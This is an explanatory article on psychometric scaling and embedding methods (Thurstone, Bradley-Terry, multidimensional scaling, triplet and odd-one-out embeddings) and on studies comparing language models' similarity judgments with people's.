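A good fit doesn't guarantee that there is anything to measure. *Thurstone Case V scaling*, a page of statistical software documentation from the Personality Project, includes an example in which 100 random orderings of five objects produce a nearly perfect fit. In random data, each object beats every other about half the time, so the method puts them all at nearly the same point and correctly predicts results near 50%. A researcher therefore also has to show that the gaps between objects on the scale are larger than chance would produce.

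### The Bradley-Terry model

The main alternative to Thurstone's law gives each item a positive strength $\pi$ and makes the chance of winning proportional to it:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{\pi_A}{\pi_A + \pi_B}$$

*The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) traces the model to a 1928 paper on chess by Ernst Zermelo. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952. In this model the odds multiply. A result of 84% means odds of 5.25 to 1, and 69% means odds of about 2.23 to 1, so A should beat C at odds of 11.7 to 1, or 92% of the time. Thurstone's law predicted 93%. The two models usually fit data about equally well, and many researchers use Bradley-Terry because its formula is simpler.

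The model also extends to choices among more than two options, where the chance of choosing an item is its strength divided by the total strength of all the options. This requires the odds of choosing one option over another to stay the same whatever else is available, a condition that the psychologist Duncan Luce made an axiom in 1959.

Both models need some inconsistency. If one item wins every comparison, its estimated strength is infinite. This matters for language models, because a model at a temperature close to zero gives nearly the same answer every time. Researchers can raise the temperature, vary the wording, or read the probabilities of the two answers directly. If each answer is a single token with score $z$, the gap on the Bradley-Terry scale is

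$$\log\frac{P(A)}{P(B)} = \frac{z_A - z_B}{T}$$

Halving the temperature $T$ therefore doubles every gap, which turns an 84% preference into a 96.5% one. The ratios between gaps don't change, so the order and relative spacing of the items are still meaningful. But a researcher can't conclude that one model has stronger preferences than another just because its scale is longer.

### From distances to a map

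A line is enough for weight or excellence, but concepts can resemble one another in many ways. Multidimensional scaling starts from a distance for every pair of items and finds points that reproduce those distances. Suppose a subject's judgments put hammer and saw at a distance of 1, saw and cobra at 3, and hammer and cobra at 4. The classical version of the method squares the distances, subtracts the average of each row and column of the table, adds back the overall average, and multiplies by $-\tfrac{1}{2}$:

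$$b_{ij} = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left(d_{ij}^2 - \overline{d_{i\cdot}^2} - \overline{d_{\cdot j}^2} + \overline{d_{\cdot\cdot}^2}\right)$$

If the points lie on a line with their average at zero, each $b_{ij}$ is the product of two positions:

| | Hammer | Saw | Cobra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hammer | 2.78 | 1.11 | -3.89 |
| Saw | 1.11 | 0.44 | -1.56 |
| Cobra | -3.89 | -1.56 | 5.44 |

The diagonal contains the squares of the positions, so hammer is 1.67 from the centre, saw is 0.67 and cobra is 2.33. The product for hammer and saw is positive, so they are on the same side of the centre, and cobra is on the other. The positions are therefore -1.67, -0.67 and 2.33, although reversing all three signs fits equally well.

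If hammer and cobra were only 3 apart, the items would form a triangle and need a second dimension. If they were 5 apart, no map could reproduce the distances, because going from hammer to cobra by way of saw would be shorter than going directly. With more items, a standard matrix calculation finds the coordinates, starting with the dimension that accounts for the most variation in the distances.

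The distances can come from many kinds of behaviour. In *Visual homogeneity computations in the brain enable solving property-based visual tasks*, 16 people looked for the odd object in a display. The researchers used the reciprocal of the search time as the distance between two objects, so objects that were hard to tell apart lay close together. *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (Suresh, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2023) calculated distances from lists of features, so two animals that share most of their features are neighbours on its map.

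A later version, non-metric scaling, uses only the order of the distances. It looks for points whose distances $d_{ij}$ rise and fall with the judged dissimilarities $\delta_{ij}$, and measures the misfit with a quantity called stress:

$$\text{stress} = \frac{\sum_{ij}\left(d_{ij} - g(\delta_{ij})\right)^2}{\sum_{ij} d_{ij}^2}$$

The function $g$ may stretch or squeeze the dissimilarities as long as it keeps them in order. Haghiri, Wichmann and von Luxburg (2019), in *Estimation of perceptual scales using ordinal embedding*, describe a famous result of this method, a map of 14 colours that researchers made from people's judgments of similarity without asking anyone to describe its structure. The colours form a circle, which needs two dimensions, because people judge violet and red to be similar even though they lie at opposite ends of the range of wavelengths.

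Non-metric scaling requires the complete order of the distances between items. A researcher who collects only comparisons has to sort all the pairs of items by distance, which takes about 700 comparisons for 15 items and about 12,570 for 50.

### From triplets to a map

Ordinal embedding needs far fewer comparisons. In a triplet task, the subject sees a reference item and chooses which of two others is more similar to it. Each answer says only that one distance is shorter than another. The researcher assumes that easy questions usually get the expected answer and that close ones are nearly coin tosses. If $y_i$ is the point for item $i$, one common formula for the chance of choosing $j$ over $k$ as closer to $i$ is

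$$p_{ijk} = \frac{e^{-\lVert y_i - y_j\rVert^2}}{e^{-\lVert y_i - y_j\rVert^2} + e^{-\lVert y_i - y_k\rVert^2}}$$

The subject should choose the nearer item 73% of the time if the squared distances are 1 and 2, and almost always if they are 1 and 9. This is the Bradley-Terry formula again, with each option's strength depending on how close it is to the reference item.

The computer places the points at random, then moves them in small steps to make the observed choices more probable. The search can get stuck in an arrangement that no small step improves, so Haghiri and colleagues ran it from ten random starts and kept the best result. The choices don't determine the map's orientation, so its axes have no meaning of their own.

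In *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models*, Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025) asked 77 open-weight models which of two everyday objects was more similar to a third, and told them to reply with only the object's name. They then applied ordinal embedding to the answers.

### Dimensions that people can name

The map of human judgments in Studdiford's study came from a different method, which makes the axes interpretable. The map uses THINGS, a set of 1,854 object concepts with photographs, which *THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets* describes. The 12,340 participants saw three objects at a time and chose the odd one out. They made 4.7 million choices, about 0.4% of the number needed to ask about every possible set of three once.

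Choosing the odd one out amounts to choosing the most similar pair. The method, called sparse positive similarity embedding, gives each object a list of numbers $x_i$, none of them negative. The similarity of two objects is the dot product $s_{ij} = x_i \cdot x_j$, which multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. The chance that someone treats $i$ and $j$ as the similar pair is

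$$P(i,j) = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{e^{s_{ij}} + e^{s_{ik}} + e^{s_{jk}}}$$

In an invented example, a map has two dimensions, "animal-related" and "tool-related". Hammer is at (0, 1.5), saw at (0, 1.4) and cobra at (1.6, 0). The similarity of hammer and saw is $1.5 \times 1.4 = 2.1$, and the other two pairs have a similarity of zero. People should therefore pick cobra as the odd one out about 80% of the time.

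The fitting procedure makes the choices as probable as possible while charging a penalty for every number above zero:

$$\max_{X \ge 0}\ \sum_t \log P(\text{choice}_t) - \lambda \sum_{i,k} x_{ik}$$

A larger $\lambda$ pushes more of the numbers to zero. Rotating an ordinary map leaves the distances between objects unchanged, but rotating this one would create negative values or increase the penalty, so particular axes fit the model best. Each object ends up with only a few dimensions, and a dimension can be interpreted because most objects lack it. The version in *Distributed representations of behaviour-derived object dimensions in the human visual system* has 66 dimensions, including ones researchers named "red", "round" and "animal-related".

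Researchers name the dimensions after looking at the objects with high values, so they could be reading too much into a list. *Revealing Key Dimensions Underlying the Recognition of Dynamic Human Actions* reports a check on 28 dimensions derived from similarity judgments about videos of actions. Twenty-one people who didn't know what the dimensions were supposed to mean saw example videos for each one and rated other videos on it. Similarities calculated from their ratings correlated 0.78 with those calculated from the fitted dimensions. This suggests that people can recognise and use the dimensions, but doesn't prove that people had them in mind when making the original choices.

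The THINGS map also depends on the pictures people saw. Each concept had one photograph, so a photograph of a red apple can give "apple" a high value for redness. A language model that reads only the word "apple" may differ from people for this reason alone.

### How many choices are enough?

With enough dimensions, a map can reproduce nearly any set of choices, including random ones. Researchers therefore set some choices aside, fit the map to the rest, and count how many of the held-out choices it predicts. Guessing gets half of them right when there are two options, and a third when the subject picks the odd one out of three.

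People also disagree with one another, so even a perfect map can't predict every choice. Suresh and colleagues collected 3,600 choices about 30 reptiles and tools from 18 people. A three-dimensional map fitted to 90% of the choices predicted 75% of the rest. They report that the average agreement between people was also 75%. That is a good result, but a better map may be possible. If each person gives the majority's answer 85% of the time, two people agree on about 75% of the questions, but a perfect map of the majority's answers would predict about 85% of the choices.

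The number of choices a map needs depends on the number of items $n$ and dimensions $d$. Jain, Jamieson and Nowak (2016), in *Finite Sample Prediction and Recovery Bounds for Ordinal Embedding*, derived a bound on the prediction error when the triplets are random and the answers contain mistakes. The bound implies that the number of triplets has to grow in proportion to $n\,d\log n$. Halving the part of the error that comes from having too few triplets takes about four times as many. With logarithms to base 2, the formula gives these figures:

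| Items | Dimensions | $n\,d\log_2 n$ | Number of possible triplets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 2 | 117 | 1,365 |
| 30 | 3 | 442 | 12,180 |
| 50 | 2 | 564 | 58,800 |
| 128 | 30 | 26,880 | 1,024,128 |

The last row is the design that Studdiford and colleagues used. They give the requirement as 26,900 choices, and they collected 35,000 from each model. The small raised 2 after the logarithm in their formula must be a footnote mark, because squaring the logarithm would give about 188,000.

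The theory specifies how fast the required number of triplets grows, but not the exact number. Vankadara, Lohaus and colleagues (2019), in *Insights into Ordinal Embedding Algorithms*, looked for that number by generating triplets from points whose positions they knew. On most datasets, no algorithm given fewer than half of $n\,d\log n$ triplets recovered the positions better than a random arrangement. Twice $n\,d\log n$ was enough for a good reconstruction. Studdiford's 35,000 triplets are 1.3 times $n\,d\log n$ with base-2 logarithms and 1.9 times with natural ones, well above the point where recovery fails. But most of Vankadara's triplets contained no errors, and a model that answers erratically would need more.

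The number of dimensions is also an assumption. *Dimension-Accuracy Tradeoffs in Contrastive Embeddings for Triplets, Terminals & Top-k Nearest Neighbors* (2023) proves that, for large sets, some patterns of triplet answers need a map with about half as many dimensions as there are items. Studdiford and colleagues used 30 dimensions because that many captured over 95% of the variation in the human map. A model's concepts might need more or fewer, though for three Gemma models of different sizes, maps with 20 to 30 dimensions predicted held-out choices about equally well.

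### Comparing two maps

A person's map and a model's map may show the same arrangement in different positions, at different sizes or as mirror images. Procrustes analysis shifts, rotates, reflects and rescales one map to bring its points as close as possible to those of the other. If $h_i$ is a concept's point on the human map, $\bar{h}$ the centre of that map, and $\tilde{m}_i$ the model's point after the adjustment, the share of the human map that the model's map accounts for is

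$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i \lVert h_i - \tilde{m}_i\rVert^2}{\sum_i \lVert h_i - \bar{h}\rVert^2}$$

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) doesn't need to line up the maps. It lists the distance between every pair of concepts in each system and correlates the two lists:

$$r_{\text{RSA}} = \operatorname{corr}_{i<j}\left(d^{\,\text{human}}_{ij},\ d^{\,\text{model}}_{ij}\right)$$

Because only the distances enter the formula, RSA can compare a 30-dimensional map with hidden states that contain thousands of numbers.

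The two measures can give very different values for the same maps. In the earlier example, the human positions were -1.67 for hammer, -0.67 for saw and 2.33 for cobra. Suppose a model puts them at 0, 2 and 3. The Procrustes $R^2$ is 0.79, because the order is right and the ends are roughly in place. But the pairwise distances are 1, 3 and 4 for humans and 2, 1 and 3 for the model, and these correlate only 0.33. A value of 0.79 in one paper and 0.33 in another therefore needn't mean that the models differ. The choice of measure has less effect on which models score higher. Across Studdiford's models, the two measures correlated 0.97.

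A researcher can also compare choices without fitting a map. *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* does this for models that process images. It takes a model's vectors for three pictures, finds the pair with the largest dot product, and counts how often the remaining picture is the one people chose as the odd one out.

Models can also match human judgments less well when researchers collect the two sets of choices differently. In Studdiford's study, people chose the odd one out from pictures, while models chose the word closest to a reference word. The researchers also used different fitting methods for people and models, but when they tried both methods on human judgments about 77 concepts, the two maps agreed almost perfectly ($R^2 = 0.99$). The fitting method is therefore unlikely to explain differences between people and models, but the pictures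 still might.

### Why a choice may work better than a rating

One reason to prefer triplets, which Haghiri and colleagues take from the psychologist Roger Shepard, is that people turn impressions into numbers by an unknown rule that may differ from person to person. Two people who see the same resemblances among animals might rate their similarity differently, one scoring every pair between 5 and 7 and the other using the whole scale, but they would still give the same answers to triplets. A model's tendency to pick high numbers or to agree with whatever it reads also can't affect its answers to triplets, because they involve no ratings and no statements to agree with.

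Comparisons also don't require subjects to know how their concepts are organised or to be able to describe it. They also make it harder for subjects to give answers that flatter themselves, since choosing whether a saw is more like a hammer or a cobra doesn't offer a way to look better. This second advantage mostly disappears when the options are moral values or political positions.

Each choice carries little information, so the studies need thousands of them. The zero point of a Thurstone or Bradley-Terry scale is also arbitrary, so the top item may be one the subject likes or merely the one it dislikes least. A rating can distinguish these cases.

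### Counterbalancing the order of the options

Choices are still open to position bias, such as GPT-4's strong preference for one option slot. Researchers counterbalance for this by presenting each comparison in every order. A triplet with a reference item has two orders, and a set of three from which the subject picks the odd one out has six. Studdiford and colleagues asked for the item's name instead of a letter, which removes a preference for letters but not one for positions.

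Counterbalancing keeps the bias from favouring a particular item, but simply averaging the percentages still distorts the scale. Suppose a model would choose A over B 84% of the time if order made no difference, and that its preference for the first position adds 2 to the log odds. It chooses A 97% of the time when A comes first and 42% when A comes second. The average is about 70%, so A and B look much closer together than they are. Averaging the log odds instead, as Song and colleagues did with pairs of sentences, gives back the 84%. Researchers who have only the answers can add a term for position to the Bradley-Terry model:

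$$\log\frac{P(A)}{P(B)} = \lambda_A - \lambda_B \pm \beta$$

Here $\lambda$ is the logarithm of an item's strength, and $\beta$ is the position bias, which has a plus sign when A comes first and a minus sign when A comes second.

In large triplet studies, researchers often randomise the order of the options instead of asking every question in both orders. Position bias then acts mainly as noise. A model that always chose the first option would produce a map that predicted held-out choices no better than guessing, even if its hidden states distinguished the concepts perfectly. Poor prediction may therefore reflect position bias rather than disorganised concepts. Repeating some questions in the opposite order would show which is the cause.

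### Can similarity be a distance?

A map places more similar objects closer together, but distances obey rules that similarity judgments may break. The distance from A to B equals the distance from B to A (symmetry). The direct route from A to C is never longer than the route through B (the triangle inequality). Moving a third object doesn't change the distance between the other two, and a single set of positions has to fit the answers to every question.

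The psychologist Amos Tversky challenged these rules in 1977. People more readily say that North Korea is similar to China than that China is similar to North Korea, which violates symmetry. Jamaica resembles Cuba because both are Caribbean islands, and Cuba resembled the Soviet Union because both were communist, but Jamaica and the Soviet Union had little in common, even though the triangle inequality would require them to be fairly close.

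The other options offered also affect which one people choose. When Tversky asked which country was most similar to Austria, 49% of people chose Sweden and 36% chose Hungary if the third option was Poland. When Norway replaced Poland, 14% chose Sweden and 60% chose Hungary. The odds of Sweden against Hungary fell from about 1.4 to about 0.2, although under Luce's axiom they should not have changed. Including Poland presumably made people think of politics, which separated Austria and Sweden from the communist countries, while including Norway made them think of geography.

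Tversky proposed comparing lists of features instead. If $A$ and $B$ are the features of objects $a$ and $b$, and $f$ measures how much a set of features matters, then

$$s(a,b) = \theta f(A \cap B) - \alpha f(A - B) - \beta f(B - A)$$

The first term counts the features the objects share, and the others subtract the features only one of them has. When $\alpha$ is larger than $\beta$, the features unique to the first object carry more weight. People know more about China than about North Korea, so unshared features lower the similarity score more for "China is like North Korea" than for "North Korea is like China."

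The triangle inequality is the least serious problem for maps built from choices. Suppose the dissimilarities are 1 between Jamaica and Cuba, 1 between Cuba and the Soviet Union, and 5 between Jamaica and the Soviet Union. These violate the inequality, but adding 4 to each gives 5, 5 and 9, which satisfy it and keep the same order. A method that uses only the order can always make such an adjustment, though it may need many dimensions. The sparse method handles this case more simply because it uses dot products, so Cuba can share one dimension with Jamaica and another with the Soviet Union, while Jamaica and the Soviet Union share none.

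Neither method allows for asymmetry. Triplets with a reference item can detect it, but the odd-one-out task can't, because the subject chooses a pair without saying which object is like which. Suppose a subject says that A is closer to B than to C, B is closer to C than to A, and C is closer to A than to B. If distances were symmetric, AB would have to be shorter than AC, AC shorter than BC, and BC shorter than AB, which is impossible. Random answers produce such a cycle a quarter of the time, so a researcher would need to repeat the questions to distinguish real asymmetry from noise.

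The effect of context is harder to remove. Thurstone knew that an unusually fine specimen can make the one beside it look worse, though he expected the effect to be slight for complex things such as handwriting. Random triplets put each pair of concepts in many contexts, so the resulting map shows an average over them. That average still depends on which concepts the researcher included. A cobra and a gecko are close together in a set of reptiles and tools, but their differences would matter more in a set containing only reptiles.

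The philosopher Nelson Goodman objected more generally in 1972 that any two things share countless properties, so calling them similar is uninformative unless someone specifies in what respect. At an airport, a passenger may group suitcases by owner and destination, while a pilot may group them by weight. On this view, asking which word is "most similar" leaves respondents to choose the respect, so they can give different answers without disagreeing.

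*Evaluating human-like similarity biases at every scale in Large Language Models* reports that people nevertheless agree on which two of three randomly chosen words are most related, even when all three are only weakly related, and that GPT-4 predicts their choices very well. People's agreement is good evidence that similarity is constrained in practice. It doesn't refute Goodman's logical point, because people could agree by comparing the words in the same respect by default. A shared default may be enough for a researcher who wants to map how people or models ordinarily organise concepts.

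### Do models' judgments fit these assumptions?

The evidence on language models is mostly indirect. To test whether the choice of concepts matters, Studdiford and colleagues collected 1.2 million triplets from two models, covering all 1,854 THINGS concepts. They compared the positions of their 128 concepts on this larger map with their positions on a map of the 128 alone. For Qwen 2.5 14B, the match with human judgments was about the same on both maps, and for a very small Gemma model it differed slightly. This suggests that the surrounding concepts didn't greatly distort the results, at least for the larger model. But an average over many triplets could stay the same even if context changed individual answers, and the check doesn't test symmetry.

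The design of these models does not guarantee symmetry, meaning the same answer whichever word comes first. A word's hidden states usually depend only on the words before it, so a model computes something different when "saw" comes before "hammer" than when it comes after, though training might still lead to the same answer in both cases.

Claims about what a model knows depend most on the assumption of one common space. Even for people, a map based on thousands of participants may not describe any one of them. Thurstone thought it safe to pool judgments unless prejudices for or against particular features split the group. Suresh and colleagues tested a stronger version of the assumption by using three human tasks to map the same 30 concepts. The squared Procrustes correlation between maps was 0.96 for feature lists and triplets, 0.84 for feature lists and ratings, and 0.72 for triplets and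 ratings. The feature lists came from Dutch speakers in Belgium and the other judgments from Americans, so the agreement extends across languages as well as tasks.

Maps from different tasks agreed less well for GPT-3. Suresh and colleagues suggest that this is because a language model recomputes a word's vector from the surrounding text, so there may be no stable core of concepts that every task draws on. However, the vectors could change with context and still keep roughly the same arrangement, as people's judgments do when the question changes. To find out, researchers have to map the same concepts with several tasks and compare the results. A single map isn't enough, even if it predicts held-out choices well, because those choices come from the same task.

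## Maps of concepts drawn from models' similarity judgments

A language model trained only on text has to compare colours using what people have written about them, whereas a person can look at them. A map of the model's judgments therefore shows how much of people's arrangement of colours by similarity can be recovered from text.

### Colours and pitches described in text

In *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to rate the similarity of pairs of sensations and compared the ratings with people's. The models received descriptions of the sensations, such as frequencies for pitches and hex codes for colours (six-character codes that specify amounts of red, green and blue). Each prompt included worked examples, and the researchers averaged ten ratings for each pair.

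| Domain | Correlation with people's ratings | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Pitch | 0.92 | GPT-4 |
| Loudness | 0.89 | GPT-3.5 |
| Colour | 0.84 | GPT-4 |
| Consonants | 0.57 | GPT-4 |
| Taste | 0.54 | GPT-3.5 |
| Timbre (what makes a violin sound unlike a flute) | 0.42 | GPT-3.5 |

The figure for consonants is better than it looks, because people agreed only moderately in their own ratings of consonants. Ratings from two halves of the human group correlated at 0.63 for consonants and 0.95 for pitch.

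Multidimensional scaling turned GPT-4's similarity ratings for colours into the colour wheel. GPT-3's ratings for pitch produced a spiral in which each turn is an octave, the interval between a note and one with twice its frequency. People hear notes an octave apart as alike, and the spiral places these notes close together even though many others lie between them along the curve. Before scaling, the researchers averaged the ratings for all pairs of notes separated by the same interval. This makes any curve more regular, but the extra similarity at the octave came from the ratings themselves.

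A model could produce such results from memory. Four of the six sets of human ratings were classic datasets that may have been in the training text, but Marjieh and colleagues collected the pitch and consonant ratings themselves, so those can't have been. The frequencies in the pitch task matched standard musical notes, though, and a model might have memorized a table of them. To test this, the researchers shifted each note by a tenth of a semitone, which moves middle C from 261.6 to about 263.1 hertz. GPT-4's judgments still correlated highly with people's, at 0.95.

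A model could also calculate how far apart two hex codes are, since they are numbers. But when the researchers replaced the codes with the nearest colour names, GPT-4's correlation fell only from 0.84 to 0.79. With words that people associate with each colour, it was still 0.53. Showing GPT-4 the colours as images gave 0.77, no better than the hex codes or colour names.

These checks don't rule out another explanation for the pitch results. Books on music explain that notes an octave apart sound alike, and a model could apply that rule to two frequencies without anything like hearing. GPT-4 mentioned the octave when explaining 10 of its 13 ratings for pairs with an exact 2:1 ratio. These explanations are self-reports, so they don't prove that the model used the rule. Marjieh and colleagues claim that the correlations give a lower bound on how much information about perception language contains,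 which holds whether or not the model used the rule.

In a second experiment, people and models chose one of 15 names for each of 330 colours, in English or in Russian. Russian has separate basic words for dark blue (*siniy*) and light blue (*goluboy*), and GPT-4 divided the blues in roughly the same way when prompted in Russian. Its English names agreed with people's at 0.59 on an index where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, while separate groups of English speakers agreed with each other at about 0.74. GPT-4 named colours less well when the researchers described them in coordinate systems other than hex codes, so it may have relied partly on hex codes, which often appear next to colour names on web pages.

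### The same concepts mapped with three tasks

Maps of 30 reptiles and tools drawn from people's feature lists, triplet choices and similarity ratings agreed with one another at 0.72 or better. In 2023 Suresh and colleagues gave GPT-3 the same three tasks. They asked the model five times to list the features of each concept, which yielded 580 different features. They then asked it a yes-or-no question about each pairing of concept and feature, such as whether alligators are ectothermic. In the triplet task, GPT-3 answered the same questions as people, and its map predicted 78% of the held-out choices. In the rating task, it rated the similarity of all 435 pairs of concepts from 1 to 7.

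The table gives the squared Procrustes correlations between GPT-3's maps and people's:

| GPT-3's map | People's feature lists | People's triplets | People's ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature lists | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| Triplets | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| Ratings | 0.32 | 0.14 | 0.51 |

The map built from GPT-3's ratings also accounted for less than half the variance in each of GPT-3's other maps. Suresh and colleagues concluded that the conceptual structure of language models is brittle.

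Their conclusion is hard to reconcile with some of their figures. They include the triplet map among those that did not match people's well, although the match was between 0.69 and 0.82. They also describe GPT-3's feature and triplet maps as not cohering well, although the agreement between them was 0.72, the same as the lowest figure for people. Most of the inconsistency among GPT-3's maps therefore comes from the ratings.

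Ratings are also the most vulnerable to response bias. GPT-3 may have had a reasonably stable arrangement of concepts but expressed it poorly on a seven-point scale. Marjieh and colleagues got good ratings of pitch and colour from models of the same period by giving worked examples and averaging repeated answers. Suresh and colleagues avoided special prompting because they wanted to know how stable a model's concepts are without it. In some models, step-by-step reasoning made the maps from different tasks agree more, but still much less than people's maps do.

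The high figures are less impressive than they look, for people as well as for GPT-3, because most of the maps mainly separate reptiles from tools. Suppose the gap between the two groups makes up a share $p$ of the variation in each of two maps, and the maps have nothing in common within the groups. Their squared Procrustes correlation is then about

$$R^2 \approx p^2$$

If $p$ is 0.9, the maps score 0.81 even if they differ on whether a turtle is more like a snake or a crocodile. GPT-3's triplet map did look very different from people's feature map within the two groups. The human samples were also small, with 18 people for the triplets and 10 for the ratings.

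### Newer evidence on stability

GPT-3 dates from 2020, but *Evaluating Steering Techniques using Human Similarity Judgments* still cited the result in 2025 as a fundamental difference between people and language models. In *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, Ningyu Xu, Qi Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested the proposed explanation that a model recomputes each word's vector from the surrounding text. They prompted the base model Llama 3 70B with descriptions such as "Earth's natural satellite" and had it supply the word. Each prompt began with 1 to 120 other descriptions paired with their words.

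The researchers recorded the model's hidden state for each description, then used RSA to compare the arrangement of concepts under different sets of examples. With one example in the prompt, the arrangement correlated 0.80 with the one produced by 120 examples. The correlation rose to 0.97 with 24 examples. The distances between concepts can therefore stay much the same even when the vectors change with context.

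This weakens the argument that a model can't have a stable arrangement of concepts if it recomputes its vectors. But the model did the same task every time, with only the examples changed, so different tasks might still give different maps. Ningyu Xu and colleagues also acknowledge that a model may not use this arrangement when it generates ordinary text.

How well a model's ratings match people's can depend on how the ratings are compared. In *Representational Similarity Alignment of Figurative Language in Humans and Large Language Models*, Bollepally, Yamauchi and colleagues (2026) had 211 students and several models rate 240 sentences, including idioms, sarcasm and slang. They answered 40 questions about each sentence, such as whether it was sarcastic or sentimental. The models' average ratings for each type of sentence mostly correlated well with people's. The match was often weaker,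 particularly for idioms and slang, when the researchers used RSA to compare which sentences had similar ratings. With one prompt, the distances between sarcastic sentences in Llama 3.2's ratings had almost no correlation with those in people's ratings (0.007).

GPT-4's similarity judgments came closest to people's, with RSA correlations between about 0.50 and 0.85. The paper reports the agreement between two groups of people as 0.95 to 1.00 in one place and 0.75 to 0.85 in another, so it's unclear how far GPT-4 falls short of human agreement. Among three Gemma models with 9 to 31 billion parameters, size made little difference.

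### A map of 1,854 objects

Thirty concepts from two categories reveal little about how a model organizes other concepts. *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models* (Du, Fu et al., 2024) collected 4.7 million odd-one-out choices from each of two models, matching the number of human choices behind the THINGS map. ChatGPT-3.5 received the name and a short definition of each object, while Gemini Pro Vision 1.0, which accepts images, received photographs. The study fitted each model's choices with the same sparse method that produced the human map and kept 66 dimensions.

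| | ChatGPT-3.5 | Gemini Pro Vision | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out choices that the map predicted | 56.7% | 63.4% | 64.1% |
| Estimated maximum, given inconsistent answers | 65.1% | 73.8% | 67.2% |
| Objects that the map placed in the right one of 18 categories | 83.4% | 78.3% | 87.1% |
| Dimensions that were easy to interpret, out of 66 | 60 | 57 | 62 |

Each map in the first row predicted choices from the same source, so the row measures how consistent each source's choices were, not how closely they resembled human choices. Random guessing would be right a third of the time. The estimated maximum for ChatGPT-3.5 is surprisingly low for a temperature of 0.01, at which a model should nearly always repeat its answer to the same prompt.

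Du and colleagues compared each model's dimensions with those drawn from human judgments, counting a match when a model's dimension correlated above 0.4 with a human one. They found matches for 31 of ChatGPT's 66 dimensions and 42 of Gemini's. All three maps had dimensions for animals, food and technology. The models often made finer distinctions than people. ChatGPT, for instance, had separate dimensions for vegetables, fruit, frozen treats and hot drinks. But neither model had dimensions like the human ones for red and black, and ChatGPT also lacked dimensions for shape.

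Part of the difference comes from the photographs, which show colours that a definition may leave out. ChatGPT's choices came closer to people's when the researchers gave it descriptions of the individual photographs, including colour and texture. But this doesn't explain the difference for Gemini, which was given the photographs and still didn't organize objects by colour as people did. The missing dimension shows only that colour seldom decided the model's choices, and the model may still have been able to tell red from black. Du and colleagues suggest that a prompt emphasizing colour could bring a model's choices closer to people's.

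They also compared the maps with brain scans of four people looking at natural scenes. They used RSA to test whether scenes with similar values on a map's dimensions produced similar patterns of brain activity. ChatGPT's map did about 60% as well as the human map, and Gemini's about 85%. When they instead used the dimensions to predict activity at each point in the brain, the figures rose to 90% and nearly 100%, so the size of the gap depends heavily on the method.

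All the maps matched best in areas that respond selectively to places, bodies and faces. Any map that separates animals, people and buildings would probably match fairly well there. The scenes were not among the 1,854 objects, so the researchers had to train further models to estimate each scene's values on the dimensions. Some of the match may come from this step.

### Which models match people best?

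Studdiford and colleagues compared their 77 open-weight models, which ranged from about 100 million to 42 billion parameters, to find out which features of a model's design or training lead to human-like maps. Two models are too few to determine this.

Instruction tuning was the strongest predictor of a match with human judgments. In a regression with all the features, its coefficient was 0.13, compared with 0.04 to 0.05 for the width of the model's layers and the length of text it can take in. Together the predictors accounted for 78% of the variation between models. Larger models matched people better on average ($r = 0.45$), but parameter count had no significant effect once the regression controlled for the other features. The main predictors still predicted the match when the researchers repeated the study with 213 emotion words.

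A few developers publish versions of a model from successive training stages, which allows a more direct comparison. Training on example answers and on preferences between answers tended to improve the match, while reinforcement learning on problems with checkable solutions changed it little.

Studdiford and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning brings a model's representations closer to people's. But the tuning may just make the model better at doing the task. A base model that continues the text instead of naming one of the two objects produces a poor map, no matter what it knows about them. Hu and Levy found the same problem with questions about grammar. The match between models and people correlated at 0.68 with scores on IFEval, a test of following instructions, which fits this explanation. It can't be the full explanation, though, because the match correlated slightly more strongly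 with tests of broad knowledge and reasoning.

The test scores that developers already report are an imperfect substitute for collecting 35,000 choices to measure how closely a model's similarity judgments match people's. The best substitute was BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. Its scores correlated 0.74 with the match, which means they account for about 55% of the variation. For MuSR, a test of reasoning about long stories, the correlation was only 0.36. GPT-5.4 scored 90.9 on BIG-Bench Hard, yet several open models with much lower scores matched people better.

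The effect of training on images differed between the two studies. In Du's study, Gemini matched people better than ChatGPT did. In Studdiford's, models trained on images did slightly worse than text-only models after controlling for other features. Gemini was shown pictures during the test, as people were, whereas all of Studdiford's models were given only words. Studdiford and colleagues also warn that their sample included few models trained on images.

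The match also varied between concepts. It was better for furniture and containers than for animals and food, and better for concrete objects and typical members of a category. Words with several meanings matched less well, perhaps because a bare word such as "bat" doesn't indicate which meaning the photograph showed.

### Feelings, senses and movements

The missing colour dimensions suggest that text conveys some aspects of a concept better than others. Qihui Xu, Yingying Peng and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, using ratings of about 4,442 words on 18 scales. Seven scales covered properties such as pleasantness, emotional arousal and how easy something is to imagine. Six measured how much people experience a thing through each sense, including awareness of the inside of the body, and five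 measured how much they experience it through actions with a particular part of the body. The human ratings came from two published collections with 829 and 3,500 raters. The models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's PaLM and Gemini.

The researchers tested whether a model agreed with individual people less than people agreed with one another. They found no evidence of a shortfall in 16 of 28 comparisons on the non-sensory scales, 4 of 24 for the senses and 2 of 20 for movement. They also treated each word's ratings within a domain as a position and used RSA to compare the distances between words in the models' ratings with those in people's. For GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the match was closest on the non-sensory scales, slightly lower for the senses and much lower for movement. For Google's models, it was much lower for both the senses and movement than on the non-sensory scales.

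The paper's title overstates the result for GPT-4, the only model with any successes on the senses and movement. On touch and vision, GPT-4 agreed with individual people slightly better than they agreed with one another.

A model can exceed that standard and still miss much of what people share. If each person's ratings combine a shared opinion with individual variation, and two people's ratings correlate at $\rho$, then a rater who gave exactly the shared opinion would correlate at $\sqrt{\rho}$ with each of them. When $\rho = 0.36$, that rater would correlate at 0.60 with each person, so a model could score above 0.36 and still fall well short of 0.60. The failures on the senses and movement are therefore more informative than the successes elsewhere.

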